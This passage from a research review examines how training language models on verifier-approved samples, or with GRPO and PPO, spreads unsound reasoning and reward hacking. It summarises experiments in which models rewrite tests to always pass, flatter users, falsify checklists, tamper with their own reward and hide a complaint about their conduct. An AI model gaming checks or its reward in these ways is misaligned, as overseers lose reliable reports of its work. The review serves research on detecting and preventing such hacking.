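| Fine-tuned | None | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Prompted | Final answer | Outcome model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Fine-tuned | Final answer | Outcome model | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| Fine-tuned | None | Outcome model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Fine-tuned | None | Process model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
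| Prompted | Outcome model | Outcome model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Fine-tuned | Outcome model | Outcome model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Fine-tuned | Process model | Process model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

With majority voting, expert iteration on final answers, starting from the prompted model, answered about as many problems correctly as imitating human solutions did. But its trace error, the share of correct answers reached by faulty reasoning, was 19.8%, compared with 11.4% for imitation. As a share of all test problems, that is about 15% and 9%. The annotators often disagreed. If only errors marked by both annotators count, trace error is 7.9% for expert iteration and 4.8% for imitation. If errors marked by either annotator count, it is 31.7% and 18.0%.

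This comparison doesn't show that expert iteration damaged the reasoning, because Uesato and colleagues did not measure the prompted model's trace error before training. They did measure trace error before and after expert iteration for the model that had already been fine-tuned on human solutions. Expert iteration on final answers lowered that model's final-answer error from 22.3% to 20.2%. Its trace error went from 11.4% to 12.1%, which is not a statistically significant change, so training against an answer key had no clear effect on the soundness of its reasoning.

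Some trace errors are also less serious than others. In one example, the model correctly multiplied 3 by 2 and then by 2 again to find how many face masks a man uses in two days, but it wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day", and the annotators marked the trace as wrong.

Selecting with the outcome reward model instead of the answer key cut the prompted model's trace error from 12.4% to 5.5%, even though that reward model learned only from final answers. Its judgments agreed with human labels of individual steps 85% of the time, but with labels based on the final answer, the kind it was trained on, only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a correct step is easier for the reward model than working out the final answer. They caution that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers.

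The process reward model also remained reliable under strong optimization, when Uesato and colleagues used it to choose among 96 candidates at every step. Trace error was 3.8% after expert iteration with this model and 3.5% when they used it only to choose among finished solutions, a difference well within the noise.

### Reasoning under policy gradients

Several later studies measured unsound reasoning during policy-gradient training, but none included a selection run from the same starting model for comparison. Their rates also can't be compared with those of Uesato and colleagues, because their problems are harder and their judges are usually language models.

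In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used Qwen3-32B to check the reasoning behind right answers to mathematics problems. They found faulty reasoning behind 20% to 40% of the right answers from three open models before any reinforcement learning on these problems. They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, using an answer key to grade its answers. Accuracy rose steadily, but the share of right answers with faulty reasoning stayed at about 30%.

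These rates are far above what random guessing could produce. If a model reasons soundly 30% of the time, its unsound attempts must reach the right answer 11% to 29% of the time for 20% to 40% of the kept answers to be unsound. The judge may have exaggerated the problem, since Ding and colleagues found that many models flag trivial faults such as an unsimplified fraction. But unsound reasoning can also reach the right answer for reasons other than luck.

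In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used human annotators to help classify right answers reached by wrong reasoning. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with PPO, rewarding only right final answers. The most common fault was using an operation without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing by x without ruling out x = 0. Others included generalizing from a few cases and relying on numerical coincidences, such as cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4. In what they call a miracle step, the model states the right result without justification after a failed derivation.

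The model may produce miracle steps by recalling answers from memory. When Mang and colleagues made the model answer without reasoning, its 64 most likely answers included the right one for 83% of the problems where its solutions had miracle steps, and for 63% of those where its solutions had other faults. Picking 64 random integers from 0 to 999 would include the right answer 6.4% of the time. These results are consistent with the model having seen the answers in pretraining, but don't prove that it did.

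An answer key filters out many guesses because they are often wrong, but it does little to filter out solutions that skip a condition that turns out not to matter or that recall the answer from memory. Such solutions reach the correct answer as reliably as sound reasoning does.

The paper's PPO-trained model made 1,024 attempts at each problem from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. It reached the right answer at least once on about 58% of problems, but Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted the reasoning behind a right answer on only 26.7%. AIME answers are integers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. With this many attempts, the gap is therefore weak evidence of how often a single right answer rests on unsound reasoning.

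There is also evidence that outcome rewards improve reasoning. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) cites Wen and colleagues, who count an attempt as successful only if both its reasoning and its final answer are correct. By that measure, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards favours correct reasoning. This agrees with the guessing arithmetic, in which sound reasoning becomes more common because it succeeds more often.

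The two findings can both be true. Ding and colleagues found that faulty reasoning is most common on problems that a model rarely answers correctly. As training progresses, the model starts to get right answers on more of these problems, so the average could stay at 30% even if reasoning improved on every individual problem. However, *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) identifies a group of problems on which the reasoning behind right answers stayed poor throughout training, as scored by GPT-5-mini.

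Penalizing faulty reasoning seems to work better than waiting for it to disappear. Ding and colleagues gave a reward of 1 to right answers with sound reasoning, 0 to right answers with faulty reasoning, and −1 to wrong answers. Because GRPO compares answers within a group, a right answer with faulty reasoning is still reinforced when most of the group fails, but discouraged once most of the group reasons soundly. This reward scheme reduced the share of right answers with faulty reasoning and raised accuracy. Mang and colleagues rewarded solutions by their score on a rubric written for each problem, which cut miracle steps from 175 to 50. Minor errors that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, apparently because the model wrote out more of its reasoning.

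A model can also exploit a reward for reasoning. When Ding and colleagues rewarded a model for the proportion of steps before its first error, it learned to leave out uncertain steps.

### Reinforcement learning after imitating faulty traces

Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, examined whether the damage from imitating bad reasoning lasts. They inserted errors into GSM8K's human-written solutions, fine-tuned OLMo-2-1B on the result, and then ran GRPO with the correct answer key. They made 361 versions of the training data, varying the kind of error, its position, the share of corrupted solutions, and whether the error reached the final answer.

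Fine-tuning on correct solutions gave 43.6% accuracy, counting a problem as solved if either of two attempts was right. When every solution was corrupted, the average fell to 13.8%. After GRPO, the model fine-tuned on correct solutions reached roughly 60%, and average accuracy was within half a percentage point of that at every share of corruption.

The versions closest to a STaR training set combined faulty reasoning with the right final answer. Training on them reduced accuracy least before GRPO, while training on correct reasoning followed by a wrong answer reduced it most. But the researchers planted the errors in human-written solutions, whereas STaR keeps mistakes that the model already tends to make, which may be harder to remove, especially if they still lead to right answers. Misra and colleagues measured only final answers, so the recovered models may have kept some of the faulty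 reasoning.

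## Experiments that imitate samples from exploitable tasks

An exploit earns approval for a wrong answer, whereas unsound reasoning that reaches the right answer at least gives the developer that answer. A model that learns an exploit on one task may also go on to exploit other verifiers. Researchers have studied this by fine-tuning models on approved samples from tasks with a known loophole. In some experiments the model wrote its own training samples, as in rejection-sampling fine-tuning, and in others a stronger teacher wrote them. The theory's limits on how common an exploit can become don't cover training on a teacher's samples, because they assume that the model imitates its own.

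### Expert iteration on tasks that reward flattery

In 2024, AI safety researchers used expert iteration to test whether exploits learned on some tasks would spread to others. They first fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to reason in a scratchpad that the verifier ignored. In each of 15 rounds, the model then wrote five responses to each of 400 prompts, 100 from each of four datasets. The researchers fine-tuned it on the highest-scoring response to each prompt.

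All the questions were multiple choice. Two datasets rewarded the model for agreeing with a user's opinion or factual mistake. A third rewarded it for telling a person what they already believed, even when events the person hadn't seen had made the belief false. The fourth listed in the prompt the points a grader would give each option, and rewarded the model for picking the option with the most points.

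The researchers measured hacking on four other datasets. In two, the model could choose an unethical action that would win it approval or reward. In the third, it chose between a sound program and one that just returned the expected outputs of the listed tests, one of which was wrong. In the fourth, it sorted a user's email and could hide a complaint about its own conduct. Hacking was on average 2.6 times as common after training as before. The increase ranged from 1 percentage point on the email task to 19 points on the choice of programs.

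In a sample of scratchpads labelled by GPT-4 Turbo, the trained model also thought more often about what its user or grader believed and how its answer would be judged. This reasoning helps on several of the training datasets, which may be why it became more common. In one published example, the model reasoned that an optimistic researcher would most likely agree with an optimistic claim, and then agreed with it. One reader suggested that the model may have thought its job was to predict the user's answer. A member of the team accepted that this was possible, but pointed out that in other scratchpads the model distinguished the user's view from the answer it should give.

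So selection can spread exploits to new tasks without any policy gradient. We can't infer from this experiment how quickly a rare exploit would spread, because the verifiers for these datasets rewarded only exploits. If the model exploited a question on 30% of its attempts, at least one of five responses would be an exploit 83% of the time, and best-of-5 would pick it. The researchers noted that real training data contains a much smaller proportion of such prompts. They also didn't run PPO or a similar algorithm, so we can't tell which method would have spread the exploits more.

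Some of the increase may come from fine-tuning in general. When the researchers trained the model on helpful, honest and harmless responses from GPT-4, hacking still became more common in most of their settings. To control for this, another test fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3.5 Turbo on 500 of its own answers to opinion questions, selected because they agreed with the user, and another copy on 500 unfiltered answers. The copy trained on the filtered answers earned more proxy reward on every dataset except the program and email tasks. One round of selection for flattery therefore affected fairly similar tasks, but not the choice of programs, where the 15-round run had its largest gain.

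### Exploits too rare to select

In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4o-mini produced some exploits too rarely for selection to reinforce them. They trained the model on tasks from a series, designed by an earlier team, in which the exploits become increasingly serious. The first two tasks reward flattery and the next two reward falsifying a checklist. In the fifth, which they used only for testing, the model can rewrite the function that computes its own reward.

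The researchers ran one round of selection per task. The latest model attempted the task, and they fine-tuned it on the attempts that scored above a threshold, then used the resulting model for the next task. If fewer than ten attempts passed, they ended the run. With one attempt per prompt, two of the three runs ended after the second task, and no model in any run tampered with its reward.

In a second version, the model saw its score after a failed attempt, reflected on how to improve it, and tried again, up to five times. The successful attempt was added to the training set. With the same budget of output tokens, two of three runs produced some reward tampering, though very rarely. The trained models had only one attempt in these tests, so fine-tuning had carried the tendency over to situations without reflection.

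Reflection made such a difference because the cap on imitation depends on how likely the sampling process is to produce the exploit. Before any training, GPT-4o-mini never falsified the harder checklist in 10,000 single attempts, which suggests a rate below about 0.03%. When it could reflect and retry, it falsified the checklist in 2% of its runs. Giving the model feedback while collecting samples can therefore introduce exploits that ordinary sampling would almost never include. McKee-Reid and colleagues caution that they tested one model on a small scale, and the experiment was designed so that every passing attempt was an exploit.

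Policy gradients also have trouble learning rare exploits. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the open AI research group EleutherAI, describes about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Each kind has its own vulnerable verifier, and each problem description contains a clue to the exploit. EleutherAI trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on these problems by reinforcement learning, varying the training settings, the mix of exploits and the number of attempts. The models learned to hack only very slowly, or not at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits.

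In one of these runs, the gap between the vulnerable verifier's reward and a secure verifier's reward grew about five times more slowly than the reward itself. The gap also overstates the amount of hacking, because many of the discrepancies came from honest attempts with bugs that the weaker tests missed. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) reports a similar result for GRPO with a language model as the judge. Most of its runs start from a model already fine-tuned to give some exploitable responses. In one run without this fine-tuning, the judge was built to be exploitable, but the model gave only five responses of the relevant kind in 76,800 samples and never adopted the exploit.

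Reinforcement learning therefore does not always find a loophole that selection misses. If a model almost never samples the exploit, both methods may miss it. The outcome then depends on whether an earlier stage of training has made the exploit more common.

### A teacher's exploits

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) examined one way this can happen. In the number game Countdown, players combine given numbers, such as 6, 10, 83 and 96, to reach a target, such as 57. In the paper's version, the model receives two Python files, one for its solution and one with the test, and returns both. The verifier then runs the returned test. The model can therefore pass by solving the puzzle, rewriting the test to accept anything, or changing the target to a number it can reach. An exact check against the original puzzle gives the true reward.

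The samples came from a teacher, OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini, which wrote about 16,000 solutions. Khalifa and colleagues kept the 15,599 that passed the flawed test. About 1.2% of these, or roughly 190, were exploits. Nobody had asked o4-mini to cheat, but it sometimes did so when it could not find a solution. The researchers fine-tuned models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on the kept samples, then ran GRPO on new puzzles with the flawed test as the main source of reward. They ran two controls:

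| Training | Hacking on Countdown-Code |
| --- | --- |
| GRPO only | 2 of 8 models learned to hack |
| Imitation of the filtered samples only | Near zero |
| Imitation, then GRPO | Several models hacked, two of them on over 96% of problems |
| Imitation with all exploits removed, then GRPO (one model) | Near zero |

The last row is the best evidence that the exploits in the filtered data caused the later hacking. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of the two models that otherwise ended above 96%, solved about 78% of puzzles honestly when the exploits were removed before the same GRPO run. With the exploits left in, its true reward fell during GRPO, so hacking replaced some of its earlier honest solutions.

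Testing the models straight after imitation would have revealed almost nothing wrong, but GRPO then raised hacking sharply within about 100 steps. This fits Moya and colleagues' result on exploits that work on many prompts, since each puzzle needs its own expression but a test that always returns True works on all of them.

In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) repeated the imitation phase on Qwen3-8B with the same code and data. Afterwards, 4.7% of the model's answers were exploits. At that rate, a GRPO batch of 32 puzzles with eight answers each contains about 12 exploits. The unprepared model in the judging experiment gave fewer than half as many in its entire run. Ward and colleagues then trained their model with plain GRPO, and it learned to replace the test with a trivial one on most attempts.

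The exploit rate of 4.7% is about four times the share of exploits in the training data, whereas a perfect imitator would match that share on the same puzzles. One likely reason is that the teacher, o4-mini, cheated mainly when stuck. The filter rejected about 400 of its solutions. If each of these was for a puzzle it failed to solve, it cheated on about a third of the puzzles it could not solve honestly. A weaker student that copied this habit exactly and got stuck on 30% of puzzles would produce exploits about 10% of the time. The share of exploits in a teacher's data can therefore understate how often a student will use them.

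The teacher's samples also affected which exploit the model learned. After imitation and GRPO, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct nearly always overrode the test. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one of the two models that learned to hack from GRPO alone, left the test intact and changed the target on about 60% of problems.

Khalifa and colleagues describe the common practice of filtering a stronger model's solutions by test results before reinforcement learning. Their results are weaker evidence about a model that learns from its own approved answers, because a student can learn from a teacher an exploit that it would never have tried. Hacking was rare after imitation alone, but the researchers followed one round of imitation with hundreds of GRPO steps instead of further rounds of selection, so we can't tell whether expert iteration would have kept it rare.

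### How many exploits are needed

Some models resisted. Llama-3.1-8B hardly hacked at all, even after imitating the teacher's exploits and training with GRPO, and Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. To see whether the small models had simply met too few exploits, Khalifa and colleagues built training sets of exactly 2,000 samples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were exploits. They then ran GRPO as before. The approximate hacking rates at the end were:

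| Model | 5% exploits | 10% or 20% exploits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 80% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 19% | 45–52% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 40% | 45–52% |

In all three models, hacking took off latest with 5% exploits. The share of exploits affected only how soon hacking began in Llama-3.2-3B, but it also affected the final hacking rate in the two Qwen models.

The number of exploits seems to matter less than their share. Llama-3.2-3B's hacking rate stayed below 20% after training on roughly 190 exploits among 15,599 samples, but reached about 80% after training on 100 exploits among 2,000. But the smaller dataset also gave the model much less practice at solving puzzles honestly, and a model that often fails has more to gain from an exploit. The version with 20% exploits needs 400 of them, about twice as many as the original filtered set contained, so the researchers must have repeated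 some or collected more.

With GRPO alone, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-3B hacked on about 60% of problems. After imitating data with 5% exploits, it plateaued at 19%. If these figures are comparable, imitating mostly honest solutions surprisingly made this model hack less. Imitation may have taught it to solve more puzzles, so that GRPO reinforced changes to the target less often. Contaminated data would then harm a model that doesn't hack by itself but could still help one that does.

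A 5% share of exploits isn't high for data filtered by a flawed verifier. In the earlier example of easy and hard prompts, keeping one approved answer per prompt gave a set that was about 46% exploits.

Removing the exploits first works well, but in Countdown-Code it required an exact check of every solution. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) tried to find exploits without such a check. They studied tasks with known loopholes, including mathematics problems whose prompts contained the answer disguised as a problem number. For each response, they computed how training on it would change the model's weights, then sorted the responses into two groups by these changes. A strong language model read 16 responses from each group to judge which group exploited the loopholes.

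When they used this method to choose samples for rejection fine-tuning, the trained models hacked less and did better on the real task. The method closed part of the gap between models trained with the loophole and models trained on the same kind of task without one. That gap is itself evidence that selection can teach a model to depend on a loophole, even without a later policy-gradient stage.

### Spread to other coding tasks

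Khalifa and colleagues also tested whether hacking learned on Countdown puzzles would appear in ordinary programming. They used HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, and showed the model up to three tests per problem and hid the rest. A smaller language model, GPT-5-nano, then judged whether each solution that passed the visible tests was an exploit, such as a program that returned the expected outputs from a list. Its judgments agreed moderately to substantially with human annotators' judgments.

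The rate rose from 4% in the original Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to 41% at the end of GRPO, and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On harder LeetCode problems, the rates ended between 10% and 14%. The models had learned to rewrite a test on Countdown but copied the visible answers on HumanEval, so the behavior that spread was not limited to one exploit.

These rates are shares of the solutions that passed the visible tests, so a loss of ordinary programming skill would also raise them. If a model gives 4 exploits and 96 honest solutions that pass, its rate is 4%. If it later gives 4 exploits and only 6 honest solutions that pass, its rate is 40%, although it hacks no more often. GRPO also seems to have caused much of the spread. Qwen3-8B's rate was still 3% after imitation and reached 17% only after GRPO.

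Imitation can also spread exploits by itself if the training data contains enough of them. After reinforcement learning failed to produce hacking, EleutherAI fine-tuned models on 371 examples covering 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on 13 other kinds. When the prompt asked for exploits, GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, and Qwen 3 32B each found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% of the problems, while Qwen exploited fewer than 5%. Qwen's lower tendency to use exploits unprompted may also be why the Qwen models were so slow to hack under reinforcement learning.

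The same pattern appears outside programming. *School of Reward Hacks* is a dataset of 1,073 conversations in which GPT-4o gives poor responses that score well on a metric named by the user. According to *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs*, models fine-tuned on these conversations exploited reward functions not seen in training. Data made up largely of exploits is an extreme case, however, and these results don't show how far the behavior would generalize if exploits were 1% of the data and no reinforcement learning were used.

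A filter that searches a model's reasoning for a stated intention to cheat would miss many of the first exploits, which are the ones that later training reinforces. In a later experiment, EleutherAI fine-tuned GPT-OSS 20B on exploits and searched its reasoning for words such as "cheat" and "bypass". At an early checkpoint, the reasoning for 35 of 56 successful exploits contained no such words. The model had reasoned innocently and happened to write code that passed. At a later checkpoint, when exploits were far more common, the words were missing for only 32 of 192.

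### Honest answers to a dishonest prompt

Conversely, an answer can be honest while the reasoning behind it is suspicious. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout (2025) trained a model on its own samples after removing every exploit they could find, and the model still hacked more. They gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems with several tests, one of which was wrong, so the model could pass them all only by writing a special case for the wrong one. When they also told it to pass the tests even if this required special cases, 28% of its programs were exploits.

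They drew ten samples for each problem and kept one honest program at random, dropping any problem for which all ten were exploits. They then removed the instruction from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on these programs. On new problems of the same kind, the model hacked significantly more often than before. When they left the instruction in place during training, hacking fell, as one would expect from training on honest programs.

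Training on the same samples from GPT-4o-mini made GPT-4o hack more but made GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked a lot, hack less. Even those two models hacked more after training without the instruction than after training with it.

The samples' reasoning provides one explanation. About half of the kept samples mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noticed that one was wrong. When the instruction is removed from the prompt for training, the model learns to bring up the tests and their errors unprompted. It also learns to end honestly, but that effect may be weaker because it usually did so already. A model that already thinks about the tests and often writes special cases has more to learn from the honest endings, which would explain why GPT-4.1 improved.

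A second explanation is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though their content doesn't seem to express it. This works mainly between models with the same origin. The samples also affected other models, so subliminal learning can't explain the whole effect, but it may have added to the effect on GPT-4o-mini, which was the strongest. In a later comment, ariana_azarbal called both explanations probable and suggested having another model rewrite the reasoning to tell the two apart. Several readers proposed a simpler test, training on the programs alone. The original experiment included neither test.

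Another reader suspected the selection step, because the filter might have removed every problem on which hacking comes naturally and left only problems where the model talked about hacking but had little opportunity to do it. Drawing ten samples per problem makes this less likely. Even if the model hacked a problem on 90% of its attempts, there would be a 65% chance that at least one of ten independent samples was honest.

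A few missed exploits seem unlikely to explain the result. A language model decided which programs were exploits, and its labels weren't perfect. But there were only 146 training samples, so the researchers could check many of them by hand. They also searched for suspicious words and removed two or three exploits that the judge had missed. They had first seen the effect in a multiple-choice version of the task, where the model picked one of two programs and no judge was needed.

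The labels identified exploits perfectly but did not record whether a program was correct. One of the ten randomly chosen samples the researchers published is supposed to count the swaps needed to sort a list of 0s and 1s, but it counts the 0s on the wrong side of each 1. It returns 1 for the list 0, 1, which is already sorted. A filter for true correctness would have removed this program but kept a correct one with equally suspicious reasoning.

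ariana_azarbal and colleagues also report that training on honest programs without the instruction produced nearly as much hacking as training on exploits with the instruction. That sounds alarming, but as one reader pointed out, the comparison is uneven. A model trained on exploits together with an instruction to write them may learn to hack only when told to. When the researchers trained on exploits without the instruction, hacking rose the most.

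They say this mechanism is almost certainly not why today's leading models hack, and few developers would encourage exploits while collecting data. But changing the prompt between sampling and training is common. STaR, for example, deletes its hints before training. The experiment gives reason to expect that rationales written with a hint carry traces of it into training even when their conclusions are right.

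The same mechanism can also help developers. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* describes an experiment that used prompts from *School of Reward Hacks*. GPT-4.1-mini wrote 50 responses to each prompt, a judge picked the one that scored best on the flawed metric, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the picks. Training with the original prompts taught the model to game metrics, but changing the prompts before training prevented this. ariana_azarbal reports good results in two settings from sampling under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour and training under one that encourages it. The picks then contain less misbehaviour than the training prompt encourages, so the model learns to misbehave less than it is prompted to.

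## Experiments with policy gradients and known verifier flaws

Researchers who plant a flaw in a verifier, or know of an existing one, can track proxy reward and true reward separately throughout training. Most such experiments use GRPO or a similar method. The main ones did not include a selection run, so we can only use the theory of selection to predict how imitation would have turned out with the same verifier.

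Gupta and Joshi sort the results of their 58 studies by kind of error. Random errors mostly slow training down. False positives that the model can learn to trigger cause it to stall or collapse. Systematic errors that the model cannot exploit reduce accuracy gradually or do limited harm. The evidence comes from a narrow range of models, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

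### Random errors

A verifier with random errors approves a right answer with probability 1 − FNR, where FNR is the false-negative rate, and a wrong answer with probability FPR, the false-positive rate. The difference between these probabilities is

$$J = 1-\mathrm{FPR}-\mathrm{FNR}$$

A perfect verifier has J = 1, and one that ignores correctness has J = 0. GRPO compares answers within a group, so any reward that right and wrong answers receive equally cancels out and only the difference J remains. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive what follows. If p is the probability that the model answers a question wrongly, then in the simplest case

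$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where η is the learning rate and σ(p) is the standard deviation of the rewards. Every factor except J is positive, so the model improves if J is positive and gets worse if J is negative. According to this model, noise with a positive J changes the speed of training but not where it ends. With J = 0.5, training should take roughly twice as many steps.

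Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on about 10,000 Python problems while flipping verdicts at random. The model solved 12.8% of new problems before training. The last column of the table is calculated, not measured. It gives the number of rounds that a perfect imitator of approved answers would need to raise its accuracy on a question from 12.8% to 90%.

| Random errors | J | Accuracy after GRPO | Rounds of perfect imitation to reach 90% |
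| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.0 | 20.8% | 1 |
| 20% false positives, 10% false negatives | 0.7 | 18.6% | 3 |
| 70% false negatives | 0.3 | 16.0% | 1 |
| 70% false positives | 0.3 | 14.6% | 12 |
| 50% of each | 0 | 13.4% | Never |
| 60% false positives, 50% false negatives | −0.1 | 0.2% | Never |

The experiment supports the prediction about direction. It can't confirm that noisy and clean training end in the same place, because the runs stopped after 1,410 steps with the noisy ones still behind. Rad and colleagues also show that with a KL penalty the model settles at a level that depends on J, so longer training would not close the gap. Some models tolerate less noise than the formula implies. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of questions had their rewards flipped, even though J is still 0.4 at that rate, while Qwen2.5-7B lost only about 4 points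 on a mathematics benchmark with 40% flipped.

False positives did more damage than false negatives at the same J. Rad and colleagues link this to their long-run convergence rates, but those rates are better for a verifier with no false negatives, which is the opposite of what they observed. A better explanation is that most answers are wrong at the start of training, so a verifier that makes only false negatives approves very few, and GRPO gives an approval more weight when approvals are rare.

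Imitation should have the same tipping point as GRPO, because each round multiplies the ratio of right to wrong answers by (1 − FNR)/FPR, which exceeds 1 exactly when J is positive. But false negatives matter much less for imitation, because it depends on the ratio of 1 − FNR to FPR and not on their difference. A verifier that rejects 70% of right answers and every wrong one leaves only right answers in the training set, although the developer must draw about 26 samples for each one kept. Imitation should also do less harm when J is negative. At J = −0.1, one round would lower accuracy from 12.8% to 10.9%, and it would take 25 rounds to do as much damage as GRPO did.

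These calculations assume that the verifier makes new random errors in every round. A fixed test suite gives the same program the same verdict each time, so repeated imitation would not remove a wrong program that passes.

### Planted triggers

Egashira and colleagues planted both random and systematic errors in an exact checker for decimal sums with three to six terms. In some runs, the checker approved any answer containing a chosen word, whether or not the sum was right. They trained two models for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and then measured accuracy on new sums:

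| Verifier | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Also approves half of wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Also approves answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Also approves answers containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Also approves answers containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The two trigger words had such different effects because of what the models wrote around them. With "Certainly", the model began its answer with the word and then did most of its arithmetic correctly. With "python", it wrote a program for the sum and then made up the program's output.

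To predict the outcome, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's conditional advantage. They take every answer from the starting model that contains the trigger, compute the advantage it would receive from an exact verifier, and average the results. The number is positive if answers with the trigger tend to be better than other answers to the same question. They then trained OLMo about 60 times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Four of the runs show the pattern:

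| Trigger | Conditional advantage | Initial frequency | True reward after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "to the result" | 0.27 | 12.1% | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 0.21 | 5.1% | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 0.02 |

Gupta and Joshi summarize the predictor as conditional advantage times initial frequency. This product ranks the four runs incorrectly, since the two triggers with negative products gave the best and the worst results. Egashira and colleagues treat the two factors separately. A common trigger with a negative conditional advantage leads to collapse, as in the "reason step by" run, where the model ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering. A rare trigger with a negative conditional advantage disappears, because training also rewards right answers, which seldom contain it. A trigger with a positive conditional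 advantage spreads along with correct arithmetic until nearly every answer passes, and then learning stalls.

OLMo's accuracy before training, 16.2% of sums, allows an estimate of what imitation would have done in the two negative cases. The estimate assumes that all questions were equally hard and that answers containing the trigger phrase were right no more often than the rest. A perfect imitator of the approved answers would then get 56% to 60% right with "reason step by" as the trigger, compared with 2% for policy gradient. With "let me verify", it would get 73% to 77% right, compared with 89% for policy gradient. So imitation would have prevented the collapse but preserved an exploit that policy gradient removed. The three-answer model of Moya and colleagues gave the same contrast.

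A trigger that works only some of the time is much less dangerous. When "python" earned approval for 80% of wrong answers, training was slow but did not collapse completely, and Qwen began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, the models did not exploit the trigger, and training was nearly as good as with an exact verifier. This is probably because actually doing the arithmetic eventually earns a reward of about 0.9, while faking a program's output earns 1.0 if the trigger always works but only 0.8 or 0.5 in these runs. Repeated imitation should also gradually eliminate such an exploit. If "reason step by" had worked half the time, each round would have halved the number of exploits relative to right answers, and a perfect imitator would have reached about 91% accuracy after three rounds.

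The verifier's initial error rate was a poor predictor of how much it harmed training. Egashira and colleagues changed the checker that approved nearly correct answers so that it accepted errors on only one side of the right answer. This reduced false positives at the start, but the models ended up less accurate, apparently because training pushed them to overestimate or underestimate. False negatives did less harm, even in extreme cases. When one checker rejected every answer written in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, OLMo learned to get past the language detector by repeating words, and both then improved at arithmetic.

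Using an exact verifier on every tenth step was mostly enough to turn a stalled run into a slow one, but preventing collapse took one on every second step. The models usually kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic. In theory, selection would need less exact verification. After one full round with an exact verifier, a model that perfectly imitated the approved answers would give only right answers, so the flawed verifier would have no exploits to approve in later rounds. A real model would still make some mistakes, so exploits could return.

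### Tests that miss bugs

Planted triggers are easy to exploit by design. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* reports on flaws already present in MBPP, a widely used set of Python tasks with about three tests per task. One group of models trained on the original tests and another on a separate suite with about 105 tests per task. Everything else was the same, including the 250 tasks, the 400 GRPO steps and the five random seeds. The researcher registered the main analysis before seeing the results.

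Training on the original tests gave a training reward 8.37 points higher than training on the larger suite. On new tasks scored with the larger suite, the models trained on the original tests were 0.20 points behind, and the analysis ruled out a gap of more than 0.75 points at 95% confidence. False positives made up about 15% of the approved programs throughout training. A follow-up with twelve 800-step runs on two other model families also found no growth in the share of approval that went to groups of samples in which every passing program was wrong. However, the test was sensitive enough to be convincing for only one of the families.

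The models did not seem to be learning to exploit the tests. The untrained models already produced the same kinds of wrong output, which passed the original tests. On the task with the most persistent false positives, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different. GRPO also gave little incentive to produce these programs, because a wrong program and a right one in the same group earn the same reward if both pass. Each bug was specific to one task, so no single trick could earn reward across many tasks the way overriding the test did in Countdown-Code.

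This result is reassuring, but only for a mild case. The models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and improved by 2 to 3 points on new MBPP tasks, so a loss of 0.75 points would still have been about a third of the gain. The larger suite also rejects some good code. A detailed audit found that about 48% of the apparent false positives (uncertainty range 36% to 61%) were definitely wrong programs.

Imitation would probably have given a similar result, because a perfect imitator preserves the share of false positives on each task, and GRPO came close to doing that here. The choice of samples should also matter less than in the earlier example with easy and hard prompts. Before training, the researcher checked 16 samples per task from the untrained model against both suites and flagged 77 tasks as leaky. During training, false positives made up 46% of approved programs on those tasks and 2% on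 the others. Keeping one approved program per task would therefore give a training set with about 16% false positives, almost the same as keeping them all. Under either method, a developer could reduce false positives by repairing the flagged suites, since the worst 18 accounted for about half of all false positives.

### Judging models that can be fooled

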